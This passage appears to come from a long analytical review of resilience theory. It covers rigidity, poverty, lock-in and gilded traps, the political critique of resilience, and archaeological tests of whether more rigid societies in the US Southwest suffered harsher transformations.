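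Nelson and colleagues nevertheless propose "a folk theorem of sorts", that people can move vulnerability to other places, times or parts of a system but never eliminate it. This claim goes well beyond Bode. *Linking resilience and robustness and uncovering their trade-offs* (Homayounfar et al., 2018) argues more cautiously that tuning a system to withstand some disturbances almost always reduces its performance and probably makes it more vulnerable to other disturbances.

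Nelson and colleagues also offer a more ordinary explanation for irrigation, based on the archaeology of the US Southwest. Canals made harvests steadier from year to year, so more people could live close together. But canals also tied people to one place, in a dry region where they had long coped with depleted soil, plants and game by moving. Steady harvests therefore came with a growing population and fewer options in a severe drought.

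### Rice in Nepal and irrigation in Spain

The Stockholm Resilience Centre illustrates the trade-off with rice farming in Nepal and Spain. It says a narrow focus on fairly predictable fluctuations left rice production vulnerable to longer-term social and ecological changes, but it cites no study for the example.

Cifdaloz, Regmi and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness, vulnerability, and adaptive capacity in small-scale social-ecological systems*, modelled Nepal's Pumpa irrigation system, where farmers grow rice in flooded fields. The model has six sections of equal area, and local rules determine how long each one receives water. The researchers used it to show that rules can become so well adapted to familiar shocks that they leave farmers vulnerable to new ones. Small irrigation systems now face more variable rain and competition for water and labour. A timetable that shares a normal stream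 fairly, for example, may fail when the stream becomes erratic or when the people who maintained the channels have left for jobs elsewhere. The model shows that this trade-off can arise, but it doesn't estimate how much rice farmers have lost because of it.

The Spanish half has weaker support. Pérez, Janssen and Tenza (2011), in *Resource intruders and robustness of social-ecological systems*, studied a traditional irrigation system in south-east Spain that faced new users of the resource. Rules for sharing water among neighbours may cope with many dry years and still be useless against newcomers who aren't bound by them. This fits the general pattern, but the study is about irrigation rather than rice in particular.

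### The political critique

MacKinnon and Derickson (2012), in *From Resilience to Resourcefulness*, make three objections to applying the concept of resilience to places. They think an ecological concept becomes conservative when people apply it to social relations, because it favours preserving the existing system. They object that state agencies and experts define resilience from outside. They also think the focus on places is mistaken, because the forces that shape a place's resilience operate at the scale of capitalism as a whole. For example, a town can retrain its workers after a factory closes, but it has little say over the investment decisions that close factories. MacKinnon and Derickson would rather have community groups build "resourcefulness", the capacity to change society and pursue futures they choose themselves.

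Critics also object that resilience policy shifts the burden of coping onto the people a crisis harms. *Resilience for Whom?* (Cretney, 2014) reviews this literature and discusses the British government's Big Society programme, which encouraged volunteering and community self-reliance while reducing the state's role. Critics called the result "responsibility without power", because the state did less of the work but kept most of the power and resources. *Resilience is futile* (Diprose, 2014) argues that resilience also encourages people to tolerate insecurity and inequality, and to put off demands for change while they work on themselves.

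Much of the evidence for this critique comes from studies of policy language. Katrina Brown, for instance, analysed how major international organisations discuss resilience and found that the concept supports business as usual. Such studies are good evidence of how officials use the word, but weaker evidence of whether people ended up worse off, or whether a government that wanted to cut services would have done so anyway under another name.

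Cretney's review includes a counterexample to the claim that resilience is conservative by nature. Transition Towns, a network of community groups that began in Britain in 2005, uses resilience to argue for local currencies, community gardens and alternative energy, and against the market-centred politics that critics say the concept serves. If both sides can use it, the values of the people using it may matter more than the concept itself, as Cretney suggests. The example doesn't weaken the claim that governments, which have far more money and power than these groups, mostly use resilience conservatively.

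### How resilience researchers reply

Resilience researchers now accept much of this, and accepted some of it early. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged in 2001 that resilience can be undesirable. Lebel and colleagues say that managing resilience includes eroding it when a system is in an undesirable state.

Norström, Queiroz and colleagues (2025), including Carpenter and Brown, give the fullest recent reply in *Resilience Science Must-Knows*, a guide for decision-makers that the Global Resilience Partnership (2025) helped to produce. In response to the burden-shifting complaint, they note that some institutions cite a community's strong capacity to act as a reason not to invest in it, and they reject this reasoning. They also warn that climate adaptation projects can displace poorer residents when they create exclusive green neighbourhoods. They recommend negotiating trade-offs openly,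 as people did in the Indian cities of Surat and Indore, where talks sought to balance flood protection and local livelihoods.

The guide doesn't report what each side in Surat or Indore gave up, so these cases are better evidence that negotiation is possible than that it was fair. Negotiation also leaves the objection about scale mostly unanswered, because a city meeting has no power over world grain prices or national debt. However, the questions "of what, to what and for whom" apply to resourcefulness too, since the residents of a rich suburb can be very resourceful at keeping cheap housing out.

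### People harmed by both persistence and collapse

The question "for whom" is easiest to answer when one group gains from a system and another loses. The graziers of New South Wales are a harder case, because the wool economy hurt them while it lasted and its failure hurt them too.

For 90 years, until 1968, official policy was to divide large holdings into smaller ones. Families on the small holdings could make a living only by keeping too many sheep, which wore out the grass and let shrubs spread. Their leases gave them few rights beyond grazing. They needed permission to grow crops, and had to buy a licence and pay a royalty to use the timber. To bring the grass back, a grazier would have had to remove the sheep until enough grass had grown to carry a fire, and would have lost more income in the meantime than the recovery was worth. The graziers' position worsened the longer the system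 persisted, and they were the ones who had to leave when wool prices fell.

Asking whether the wool economy was resilient "for the graziers" doesn't help, because they both depended on it and were harmed by it. It helps to return to "resilience of what" and separate the graziers' living from the way they made it. They needed to keep making a living from the land, but relying on sheep alone, on holdings that were too small, harmed them. Those who managed to switch to goats kept their living and changed how they made it.

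Looser leases might have helped more graziers do the same. Carpenter and colleagues think the right to crop or make charcoal would have made these farms more resilient over a generation, but they add that the restrictions prevented soil degradation and kept options open for later generations. Some new uses of the land may also need the consent of Aboriginal people with claims to it, whose ancestors the graziers displaced in the nineteenth century. So a fuller answer to "for whom" includes people whose interests conflict with the graziers'. It also clarifies the central practical problem of who should pay for the lean years between one way of living and the next.

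### Who gets to fill in the blanks

Australia paid some of the people who lost out when it extended protection of the Great Barrier Reef. From 2002, the authority that runs the marine park held 360 meetings and received more than 31,000 written submissions. In 2004, it raised the share of the park closed to fishing from under 5 per cent to 33 per cent. Local fishers had objected strongly, so the authority moved some of the boundaries, and the federal government compensated commercial fishers for lost income. Lebel and colleagues say the change would have been impossible without the consultation. They may be right, but they have no similar park without consultation for comparison, and the compensation may have mattered as much as the meetings.

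Experts have a good claim to answer the parts of the question that evidence can settle, such as how close a lake is to its threshold. But their knowledge of phosphorus gives them no special authority to decide whether clear water matters more than cheap milk. The people who will live with the result have a better claim to decide that, although someone first has to determine who they are. Local users may know their own stretch of river well but misjudge how their decisions affect the wider region, and future generations cannot take part in the decision.

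Being invited to take part in resilience policy does not guarantee influence over it. Finkenbusch's *Resilience as the policing of critique* examines how such policy can welcome indigenous and local knowledge while controlling which kinds of criticism are heard.

Answering these questions settles some disagreements, because people are sometimes talking about different things. Someone who says that the bean supply recovered and someone who says that it didn't can both be right if one means for shoppers and the other means for growers. Answering the questions makes other disagreements clearer. Meerow and Newell imagine two plans for new green space in Los Angeles. In one, a city department gives priority to areas at risk of floods. In the other, a charity that wants fairer access to parks starts where residents have the least parkland. They scored every census tract, an area of about 4,000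 people, under both plans and found that tracts with a high priority under one tended to have a low priority under the other.

When Meerow and Newell combined the tracts into the city's much larger council districts, the correlation was still negative but no longer statistically significant. A planner working with districts could therefore have reported in good faith that the evidence for a conflict was weak. Meerow and Newell suggest looking for places that score well on both maps and asking a wide range of people how much weight each aim should have, but the city would still have to decide whose answers to count.

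## The rigidity trap: wealthy, tightly connected and hard to change

In some systems, people who disagree about whom the system's resilience should benefit never get to try an alternative. Holling (2001) called one such condition a rigidity trap in *Understanding the Complexity of Economic, Ecological, and Social Systems*, and the book *Panarchy* developed the idea a year later. A society in this trap has accumulated great wealth, so its potential is high. Its connectedness is high because those in charge have efficient methods of social control, which they use to suppress new ideas or expel the people who have them. Its resilience is also high, so it can withstand outside disturbances and persist long after it has stopped adapting. In a poverty trap, potential, connectedness and resilience are all low.

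| Variable | Rigidity trap | Poverty trap | Late conservation phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | High | Low | High |
| Connectedness | High | Low | High |
| Resilience | High | Low | Low |

The rigidity trap differs only in resilience from the late conservation phase, the stage at which a mature forest is ready to burn. Allison and Hobbs (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptive Capacity, and the "Lock-in Trap"*, note that three variables with two levels each give eight combinations, and that the adaptive cycle passes through only four of them. In those four, resilience is high when connectedness is low, and low when connectedness is high. In the other four, which include both traps, resilience and connectedness are either both high or both low.

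Tight connections can make a system fragile, as in a forest where fire jumps from tree to tree, so anyone who diagnoses a rigidity trap has to explain why they haven't done so there. One possible reason is that a wealthy system can pay for repairs. Another is that connections between people carry orders and information as well as shocks. A government that hears of a strike by telephone within the hour can send police before it reaches the next town, but strikers could have used the same telephone lines to spread it. We can't predict which will happen from the level of connectedness alone.

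### Why a poverty trap is a trap

In Holling's scheme, a poverty trap can follow when misuse or an outside force destroys a system's potential and diversity, as when a savanna erodes so badly that it can't recover. Allison and Hobbs suggest, as another example, societies that depend on one natural resource, such as the Pacific sardine or the Peruvian anchoveta. Researchers disagree, though, about how much of the decline in those fisheries was caused by fishing and how much by the climate.

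The table's "low" resilience for the poverty trap describes a livelihood, while its "high" for the rigidity trap describes the ruling order, so the two columns are less comparable than they look. A livelihood can have low resilience even when poverty is hard to escape. Suppose a drought forces a farming family to sell its ox. The family now has less to fall back on in the next drought, but its poverty may still persist for a long time, because without the ox it can't plough enough land to buy another one.

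### How well Holling's examples fit

Holling used caste societies, corrupt regimes rich in natural resources, large bureaucracies and the Soviet Union as illustrations rather than case studies. Some fit the definition better than others.

Caste has lasted longest. In Hindu India, birth traditionally determined a person's occupation and marriage partners, and a caste could expel members who broke its rules. The system survived many changes of ruler. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, but most Indians still marry within their caste. This persistence and social control both fit the rigidity trap well. However, castes sometimes rose in rank by adopting the customs of higher ones, so the system was less fixed than it may look from outside. Much of its wealth also belonged to the groups at the top.

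Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko (1965–1997) is a plausible case of a corrupt regime rich in resources. The regime bought loyalty with income from copper and other minerals. Because that income didn't depend on a productive population, the regime could neglect roads and schools. The ruling circle was rich and tightly controlled, but most of the country was poor and badly connected, which is closer to a poverty trap. Rebels overthrew Mobutu after copper production had collapsed and the regime had lost Western support with the end of the Cold War.

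Large bureaucracies are the least clear example of a rigidity trap. A ministry with a secure budget and long chains of approval may well stifle initiative, and governments seldom abolish ministries. But governments do reorganise them, and slow procedures often have a purpose. Requiring three signatures on every payment, for example, hinders embezzlement as well as innovation. A critic who calls a ministry trapped would have to show that it keeps failing at something it could do better under different rules.

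The Soviet Union fits the description of a rigidity trap best in its social control. In 1940, the police arrested the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who died in prison three years later, while officials promoted the mistaken theories of his rival, Trofim Lysenko. The country also had immense natural resources and a large scientific workforce, and it survived famine, a German invasion and the death of Stalin. Yet it put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, so it did not suppress novelty in every field.

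The same is true of industrial agriculture, which Holling and colleagues also proposed as a rigidity trap. According to Allison and Hobbs, Holling's group thought central control had squeezed out diversity in the industry while power, politics and profit reinforced one another. But agricultural companies constantly introduce new seeds, chemicals and machines. It would be more accurate to say that people who control a rigid system suppress the kinds of novelty that threaten their control. This narrower claim is also easier to check, because it predicts which innovators will meet opposition.

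### Resilient and brittle at the same time

Holling called the trapped system highly resilient but suggested that it also contains the causes of its own destruction. Some later writers kept only the second idea. *Navigating the adaptive cycle* (Fath, Dean and Katzmair, 2015) describes a rigid system as brittle because a few members hold most of the influence, little diversity remains and the system cannot reorganise itself.

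This disagreement is partly about definitions. Fath and colleagues define resilience as the ability to get through every phase of the adaptive cycle, including collapse and renewal. A government that avoids collapse for decades but cannot recover when one comes has low resilience by their definition, although its resilience may have been high for most of that time by Holling's.

Fath and colleagues also describe how persistence can make a system brittle. People in a mature system naturally try to delay its collapse, and may do so by using up the structures it depends on, like farmers who eat the seed corn they should have planted. This works for a while, so an observer who left too early would conclude that the system had coped.

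Naming the disturbance and the period removes the contradiction. From Stalin's death in 1953 until 1985, the Soviet Communist Party kept power through poor harvests, strikes and dissident campaigns. It was not resilient to Mikhail Gorbachev's decision, in the late 1980s, to loosen censorship and allow contested elections, and it lost power within a few years.

Holling's phrase about the seeds of destruction implies the stronger claim that a rigid system becomes easier to tip over time. Nothing in the tax office model would make this happen.

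Defenders of the concept can also wait until after the event to specify the disturbance and the time period, which lets them explain any outcome. They can attribute a rigid regime's survival to its resilience and its collapse to weaknesses it already contained. The concept is testable only if researchers measure rigidity and make a prediction beforehand. They could predict that rigid systems withstand familiar shocks better than flexible systems do, but unfamiliar shocks worse, or that the risk of collapse rises as a system becomes more rigid. Evidence could disprove either prediction, but not the claim that a rigid system will collapse at some unspecified time.

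A single collapse is very weak evidence for the second prediction. Suppose a regime has a 1-in-70 chance of falling each year, however old or rigid it is. It will last 70 years on average, about as long as the Soviet Union did, and has a little over a one-in-three chance of lasting longer. Nothing inside this regime is building up to its fall. Researchers would need to compare many cases to tell it apart from a regime that is growing more brittle. Some archaeologists have tried this with past societies.

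### A model of too much and too little control

Researchers often write about adaptive capacity but have built few formal models of it. Carpenter and Brock (2008) offer one in *Adaptive Capacity and Traps* that treats the rigidity trap and the poverty trap as opposite failures of control. They define adaptive capacity as a living system's ability to adjust its responses when its internal demands or external conditions change. This differs slightly from Walker and colleagues' definition of adaptability.

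In a city's water company, for example, the model's control variable is how closely head office dictates what the engineers do. Internal demand is how much water residents want, and a drought is an external shock. Adaptive capacity is the company's ability to change how it finds and shares out water.

When control is too strong, every district follows the same manual. Engineers stop practising other methods, and head office sees no alternative that works, which gives it another reason to enforce the manual. In the model, strong, self-reinforcing controls like these erode adaptive capacity, which raises the risk of a catastrophic breakdown. For the water company, that might happen in a drought that the manual doesn't cover.

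When control is too weak, the engineers may have good ideas, but nobody can gather the money and labour to carry one out. Carpenter and Brock describe this as a lack of focus. A shock such as a drought or a jump in demand can help by producing a pulse of adaptive capacity, as residents pay attention and officials find emergency funds. The company may escape the poverty trap if it finishes a new reservoir before the attention fades, but otherwise it ends up back where it started.

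A simple calculation, which is not Carpenter and Brock's own equation, shows what an argument of this kind has to assume. Let *c* be the strength of control, from 0 to 1, and suppose that focus equals *c* and flexibility equals 1 − *c*. If adaptive capacity is their product,

*A = c(1 − c)*

then it is 0.25 when *c* is 0.5, but only 0.09 when *c* is 0.1 or 0.9. If adaptive capacity were the sum of focus and flexibility instead, it would be 1 at every level of control and neither trap would appear. So adaptation must need both focus and flexibility, with neither able to replace the other, and control must increase one at the expense of the other. This is plausible for a company run from a single office. It is less plausible for one that enforces strict safety rules but leaves its research staff alone, because there control is tight in one place and loose in another.

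Carpenter and Brock intended their model as a general building block for more detailed models of particular regions. It can show that the two traps follow from certain assumptions, but not that any actual society is in one. The model supports Fath and colleagues more than Holling on brittleness, because rigidity in it makes catastrophic breakdown more likely.

Carpenter, Brock and others later found a related effect when they simulated managers trying to keep a polluted lake, a cattle range and a fishery from fluctuating (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2015). Under tight control, fish stocks collapsed at lower harvests than before, and shrubs replaced grass even when few cattle were grazing. In a statement published by the university, Carpenter warned that "when we make complex systems too predictable, we set the stage for collapse". His explanation is that living systems need a certain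 amount of stress.

These results support Holling's older argument about African ranches, where steady grazing removed the grasses that could survive drought. Social control that silences complaints may weaken a government in a similar way, since officials no longer hear about problems while they are small. But this is only an analogy, which a model of grass and cattle can't confirm.

### The lock-in trap in Western Australia

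A poor system can also be tightly connected and hard to change. Allison and Hobbs call this a lock-in trap and define it by low potential, high connectedness and high resilience. Their term is narrower than "lock-in", which applies to both rich and poor systems. In their example, unlike Holling's, nature helps to hold the system in place. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #5 Social-ecological traps* (2016) uses the term "social-ecological trap" when social and ecological feedbacks reinforce each other. It notes that researchers have described rigidity and poverty traps mainly as social phenomena.

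The case is the farming region of Western Australia, which covers 14 million hectares. Settlers had cleared about half of its native vegetation by the late 1920s. After the Second World War, with fuel cheap and prices high, clearing accelerated to 364,000 hectares a year, and by 1969 about 90 per cent of the region had lost its native vegetation. Without deep-rooted vegetation to take up the rain, the water table rose and brought salt towards the surface. By 2000, salt affected 16 per cent of the region and had made most of that land unproductive. Forecasters expected the share to reach 33 per cent by 2050.

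The damage appeared so long after its cause that governments could dismiss it. Salt was already visible in one district when a royal commission discounted the problem in 1918. According to Allison and Hobbs, nobody took the effects of clearing seriously until the 1990s. Better wheat varieties and farming methods also kept yields rising, which hid the loss of land.

Farmers' costs rose faster than the prices they received. This pushed them to produce more from land that was wearing out, and left many without enough profit to try anything else. The number of farms fell from about 23,000 in 1968 to 9,000 in 2000. Many of the farmers who stayed had given up on passing the farm to their children, and the average age of farmers rose from 48 to 52 in the 1990s alone. Farmers and the fertiliser and seed industries came to depend more on each other. Like a firm with large sunk costs, the farming system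 might go on degrading the resource it relied on until none was left.

Whether the region is trapped depends on what the analyst includes. If the analyst considers only wheat, the region has adapted repeatedly, and Allison and Hobbs place it in the reorganisation phase of a second adaptive cycle. They diagnose a trap only when they also count the salt, the pollution and the shrinking population. Even then, the fall in the number of farms is ambiguous evidence of a trap, because some farmers adapted by merging their holdings to make them viable.

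Holling's tension between resilience and brittleness also appears here. Allison and Hobbs call the region highly resilient because land this degraded is extremely stable. They also say that it has lost resilience, because saturated subsoil can't absorb heavy rain, and they point to floods in 1999 and 2000. Both statements can be true, since the salty ground stays as it is while the farms and towns flood. But then the high resilience in their definition is mostly the resilience of the damage, whereas in Holling's rigidity trap it is the resilience of an order that people actively defend.

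### The gilded trap in Maine

Fishing communities in Maine, in the north-eastern United States, became dependent on lobster because it paid so well. In *Creation of a Gilded Trap by the High Economic Value*, Steneck, Hughes and colleagues (2011) use the term "gilded trap" for cases where attractive profits lead people collectively to discount the social and ecological risks. Lobster made up more than 80 per cent of the value of Maine's fish and seafood landings, and inflation-adjusted income from it had risen by nearly 400 per cent since 1985. Steneck and colleagues acknowledge that managers and fishers regarded this as a success.

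The boom began after people overfished cod and haddock, which used to eat lobsters. Steneck compared the result to putting all one's money in one stock (WBUR, 2011). Someone who measured only the fishery's present wealth and connectedness would miss this history. *The Historical Dynamics of Socio-ecological Traps* similarly argues that research on traps in general treats history as background rather than as a cause.

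A gilded trap resembles a rigidity trap in its wealth, but nobody has to suppress alternatives to maintain it. A lobster boat's owner is free to fish for something else but would usually earn less. The two traps also differ in resilience. An entry in SESMAD, a Dartmouth College database on shared natural resources, draws on the Maine study and describes resource users as highly vulnerable, because they have little capacity to adapt and the ecosystem is easily disturbed. The fishery persists because it is rewarding, and a disease could end it, so it is more like the late conservation phase than Holling's trap.

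Steneck and colleagues had a nearby warning in southern New England, where disease and warming water had reduced lobster numbers by more than 70 per cent and managers had proposed closing the fishery. In Long Island Sound, a die-off in the late 1990s still affected fishing communities two decades later, according to *Developing indicators of risk to environmental variability based on species dependency* (2025). Steneck and colleagues recommend managing for a wider range of species and sources of income, but accept that this is difficult before a crisis, while there is still a financial incentive to keep things as they are.

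Maine's first serious shock came from lobster prices, which dropped in 2008, recovered in 2010 and 2011, and in the summer of 2012 fell to their lowest level in 30 years. *Understanding social resilience in the Maine lobster industry* examined these episodes and found that the industry was not responding effectively. This finding supports the claim that the fishery has low adaptive capacity, although it survived both falls.

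Other evidence suggests that fishers had more options than lobster's share of income implies. *Uneven adaptive capacity among fishers in a sea of change* (2017) mapped the licences of 8,576 Maine fishers. Lobster accounted for 81 per cent of the value of the catch in 2015, but many fishers also held licences for other species. Those licences would bring in little income, however, if the other species were scarce or if thousands of lobster fishers turned to them in the same year.

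The collapse that Steneck and colleagues feared has not shown up in the value of the wider lobster trade. *A review* (2026), which covers climate, pollution and disease in lobsters, values North America's lobster fisheries in 2025 at more than 3.6 billion Canadian dollars. But that total includes Canada, and high prices can hide a falling catch. Steneck and colleagues also gave no date for a collapse, so continued prosperity can't refute their warning. A fairer test would compare how specialised and diversified ports fare after losing a similar share of their lobsters.

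## Do more rigid societies change more painfully?

Archaeologists can compare rigid and flexible societies more easily than marine scientists can compare ports, because they already know how each society ended. *Social Transformation and Its Human Costs in the Prehispanic U.S. Southwest* (Hegmon, Peeples and colleagues, 2008) examines whether the more rigid of three farming societies, none of them a state, went through harsher transformations. The idea of a rigidity trap implies that they did: a society that suppresses new ideas may delay change for a long time, but the change should then be worse when it comes.

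### Three endings

The Mimbres people of south-western New Mexico left most of their large villages in the 1100s. Some emigrated, but others moved into small hamlets nearby, where they kept using their painted pottery. Many of the villages had residents again within 50 to 100 years.

Mesa Verde, further north, emptied completely. About 10,000 people still lived in its most crowded district in 1260, but almost nobody did by 1280. Its last decades were violent, and attackers killed at least 41 people at the village of Castle Rock Pueblo. Many of those who left moved south, and today's Pueblo peoples are partly descended from them.

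The Hohokam of southern Arizona irrigated more than 16,000 acres with canals in the Phoenix Basin. Their numbers peaked around 1300 and then fell slowly, mainly because death rates rose. Skeletons from Pueblo Grande, a large settlement, show anaemia, bone loss and short lives. By 1450 the canal system no longer existed. The distinctive Hohokam pottery and buildings vanished too, although some people stayed.

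### Scoring the harm

Hegmon and colleagues ranked the three endings on ten variables, from 1 for the mildest to 3 for the harshest, allowing ties. They treated emigration as worse than moving nearby, and worst when it emptied the homeland, because emigrants then had nobody there to maintain relationships with. They counted abrupt change as harsher because it gives people less time to adjust.

| Severity variable | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
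|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people in the region | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| What happened to them | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Abruptness | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Failure to resettle the region | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Change in pottery | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Change in household organisation | 1.5 | 1.5 | No data |
| Change in ritual buildings and organisation | 1 | 2 | No data |
| Change in village layout | 1.5 | 1.5 | No data |
| Health problems | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
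| Violence | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Mean** | **1.4** | **2.1** | **2.4** |

### Scoring the rigidity

Archaeologists can't observe social control directly in a ruin, so Hegmon and colleagues looked for three things that leave traces. Integration, their stand-in for connectedness, is how much people lived and gathered in large groups. Hierarchy is how unequal people's power was. Conformity is how alike people's pots and houses were. Again, a higher rank, shown in brackets, means more rigidity.

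| Rigidity measure | Mimbres | Mesa Verde | Hohokam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration: people in settlements of 50 or more | About 50% (2) | About 30% (1) | About 90% or more (3) |
| Integration: average size of those settlements | 80 people (1) | 130 people (2) | 250 people (3) |
| Integration: people per public building | Not applicable (1) | 250 (2) | Over 450 (3) |
| Integration: public buildings per large settlement | Not applicable (1) | About 1.6 (2) | About 0.5 (3) |
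| Hierarchy: household differences | Possibly unequal access to ceremonial spaces (1) | Unequal access to special buildings and stores (2) | Clear differences in form and location (3) |
| Hierarchy: restricted public buildings | Not applicable (1) | Yes, in the last few decades (2) | Yes, behind walls (3) |
| Hierarchy: unequal burials | No (1.5) | No evidence (1.5) | Yes (3) |
| Conformity: local decorated wares | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (2) |
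| Conformity: local decorated types | 1 or 2 (2.5) | 2 (2.5) | 3 (1) |
| Conformity: local share of decorated pottery | 97% (2) | 99% (2) | 95% (2) |
| Conformity: house plans | Many forms (1) | Uniform (3) | Mostly uniform (2) |
| **Mean** | **1.5** | **2.0** | **2.5** |

The societies fall in the same order on both scales, and Hegmon and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the hypothesis. They think only the Hohokam were really trapped. The people of Mesa Verde made their institutions more rigid as conditions worsened, but then they left. The Hohokam stayed, in some places through generations of terrible health, until their canals and society collapsed.

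### How much three cases can show

Even if rigidity and severity were unrelated, three societies would rank in the same order on both by chance one time in six. The ranks also don't show the size of the differences. They are evenly spaced, although Mesa Verde had about 30,000 people, the Hohokam region 40,000 or more and the Mimbres region 5,600.

The gap in severity between Mesa Verde and the Hohokam comes mostly from missing Hohokam data. On the three variables without a Hohokam score, Hegmon and colleagues ranked only two societies, so the highest possible rank was 2. This lowers the mean for Mesa Verde but not for the Hohokam. On the seven variables scored for all three societies, the means are about 1.36 for Mimbres, 2.29 for Mesa Verde and 2.36 for the Hohokam. The rank totals for Mesa Verde and the Hohokam differ by half a rank on a single variable.

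It is safer to leave out the variables with missing scores, because archaeologists who cannot trace the later Hohokam households cannot tell how those households were organised. One could argue for scoring them as 3s, since Hohokam buildings disappeared altogether, which would raise the Hohokam mean to 2.55. The Mimbres transformation was still the mildest, and the other two were harsh in different ways. Hegmon and colleagues call the Hohokam case only slightly more severe. Two unrelated rankings would agree on the mildest of three cases one time in three.

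Population size may also explain part of the link between rigidity and severity. It counts directly towards severity, and bigger populations tend to live in bigger settlements, which count towards rigidity. Without it, Mesa Verde scores slightly higher on severity than the Hohokam across the remaining six shared variables, at 2.33 against 2.25.

Hegmon and colleagues count ill health and violence as costs of the transformation, but they also say that enduring such hardship beforehand can be a sign of rigidity. They left hardship out of the rigidity scores, so comparing the scores with the costs is not circular. Their interpretation of the Hohokam is more open to that objection, because they use the poor health at Pueblo Grande both as evidence that people were trapped and as part of the harm that the trap is supposed to explain. Much of that harm also occurred while the old order lasted.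 If health and violence are left out of the costs, Mesa Verde and the Hohokam tie at 2.3.

The rigidity scores are more robust in one respect, because the societies stay in the same order even when three of the measures are dropped. The Mimbres ranked lowest on all three for the same reason, which is that they had hardly any large public buildings. Without those measures, the societies score about 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4.

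However, the Hohokam lead comes entirely from integration and hierarchy. On conformity they have the lowest mean, 1.75, against 1.88 for Mimbres and 2.38 for Mesa Verde. That ranking depends on one extra type of painted pottery, but without it the Hohokam only move to the middle. This is a problem because conformity is the measure closest to the suppression of novelty in Holling's definition, and a society can be crowded and unequal without suppressing novelty. Pottery is a poor guide to what people dared to try, though, and Hegmon and colleagues were surprised that it varied so little.

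A lack of diversity does not always make people vulnerable, either. *Long-Term Vulnerability and Resilience*, by Nelson, Hegmon and colleagues, describes a model of farmers in northern Mexico who could grow agave, a hardy perennial, as well as maize. In the model, agave helped most where both the amount of rain and its variability were moderate, although the researchers had expected it to help most where rain was scarce and erratic. It brought no significant benefit where rainfall varied greatly.

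Another explanation for the Hohokam case is that people had nowhere to go. A regional network had once given river farmers contacts across southern Arizona, but it broke up in the late 1000s. Families at Mesa Verde, by contrast, probably still had contacts elsewhere when they needed to leave. The Hohokam were also tied to one place by their canals. Hegmon and colleagues regard such isolation as a cause of rigidity, but they did not measure whether people could leave.

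### Eighteen transformations

Ten years later, Hegmon and Peeples's *The human experience of social transformation* widened the comparison to 18 transformations, ten in the Southwest and eight in Norse Greenland, Iceland and the Faroe Islands. Specialists answered a fixed question about each variable in each case, scoring 0 for no, 0.25 for more no than yes, 0.75 for more yes than no, and 1 for yes.

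Two key variables recorded whether institutions broke down and whether the region lost its people. Six described changes that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as immigration or new kinds of household. The other seven recorded losses of "human security", a concept from the United Nations Development Programme. They covered food, the environment, access to land and tools, community, violence, health and inequalities of power.

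Hegmon and Peeples used correspondence analysis, which places cases and variables on one map so that similar cases lie close together. The method can help generate hypotheses but does not test them. The neutral changes formed no clear pattern, while losses of security clustered with breakdown and depopulation. When the seven security scores are added up, the six cases in which many or all institutions broke down average 3.4 out of 7, and the other twelve average 1.4.

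Part of this is true almost by definition, because a region that loses its people also loses its communities. But without the community score, the averages are still 2.5 and 1.1 out of 6. It is less clear which caused which. Hunger can be a cause of institutional collapse as easily as a result of it, and Hegmon and Peeples think both happened. Some societies also suffered without breaking down. In the late 1200s, Icelanders faced severe winters and starvation, and managed them under a new legal and administrative system. That episode scores 2.25, higher than the 2.0 for the end of the Mimbres villages.

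None of the larger study's 15 variables measures rigidity, so it cannot show whether rigidity predicts suffering. It mentions the rigidity trap only in passing, as something that flexible societies avoid. In its new scores for the original three endings, Mimbres is again by far the mildest, but Mesa Verde scores 5.25 and the Hohokam 5.0, so the Hohokam, the most rigid of the three, no longer have the most painful end. The scores measure change from the previous period, so long-standing ill health adds little to them.

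Anyone who added rigidity to this data set would also have to account for power differences, because they were treated as a sign of rigidity in 2008 and an increase in them was counted as one of the harms in 2018. Any correlation between rigidity and harm would then arise partly because both measures include power differences.

The 2018 scores suggest that becoming rigid caused the Hohokam considerable pain more than two centuries before their system failed, which the original hypothesis overlooks. Between about 1070 and 1100, as their regional network broke up, the Hohokam crowded into the Phoenix Basin and power became more unequal. Few people left the region, but this episode scores 3.5, the highest of any except the final collapses of the Hohokam and Mesa Verde.

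### Warning signs at Mesa Verde and Zuni

If a society becomes fragile before it changes, there might be warning signs. A system near a threshold recovers more slowly from small shocks, which ecologists call critical slowing down, so its fluctuations tend to grow. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) looked for such signs at Mesa Verde and at Zuni, in western New Mexico. Both regions suffered repeated droughts and reorganised in the 1200s, but at Zuni people stayed. Between about 1260 and 1300, the whole population there moved from scattered clusters of small buildings into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms, with no direct evidence of violence.

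Archaeologists have no yearly census of these villages, so Spielmann and colleagues used data from more than 1,000 dwellings in each region to calculate the coefficient of variation in settlement size at 50-year steps. The coefficient rose sharply before both transformations and peaked higher at Mesa Verde. The sizes of plazas, where people held communal rituals, also became much more varied at Mesa Verde but hardly varied at Zuni. Spielmann and colleagues take the variation in plaza size as a sign of rival religious and political factions.

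These signals probably would not have warned anyone. The peak at Zuni came from a few early towns that grew large while most villages stayed small, so the transformation had already begun. At Mesa Verde, the variation jumped in the late 1000s, almost two centuries before the region emptied, and then stayed high. The theory also concerns fluctuations over time, whereas the study measured differences between places at the same time.

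Spielmann and colleagues credit Zuni's milder outcome to inclusive institutions. They distinguish communal buildings open to large gatherings from restricted ones, which only small groups used. At Zuni, restricted buildings fell from 23 of 49 communal structures in 1225–1275 to none of 27 in the next half-century. But just before the transformations, the two regions had similar shares of restricted buildings, 47 per cent at Zuni and 49 per cent at Mesa Verde in 1225–1260. The disappearance of these buildings is therefore part of how Zuni changed, and an observer in 1250 could not have used it to predict which region would cope.

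Mesa Verde is also a rather poor example of a society that suppresses novelty. Its houses followed a standard plan, but in the mid-1200s its people were trying out new village layouts and religious buildings.

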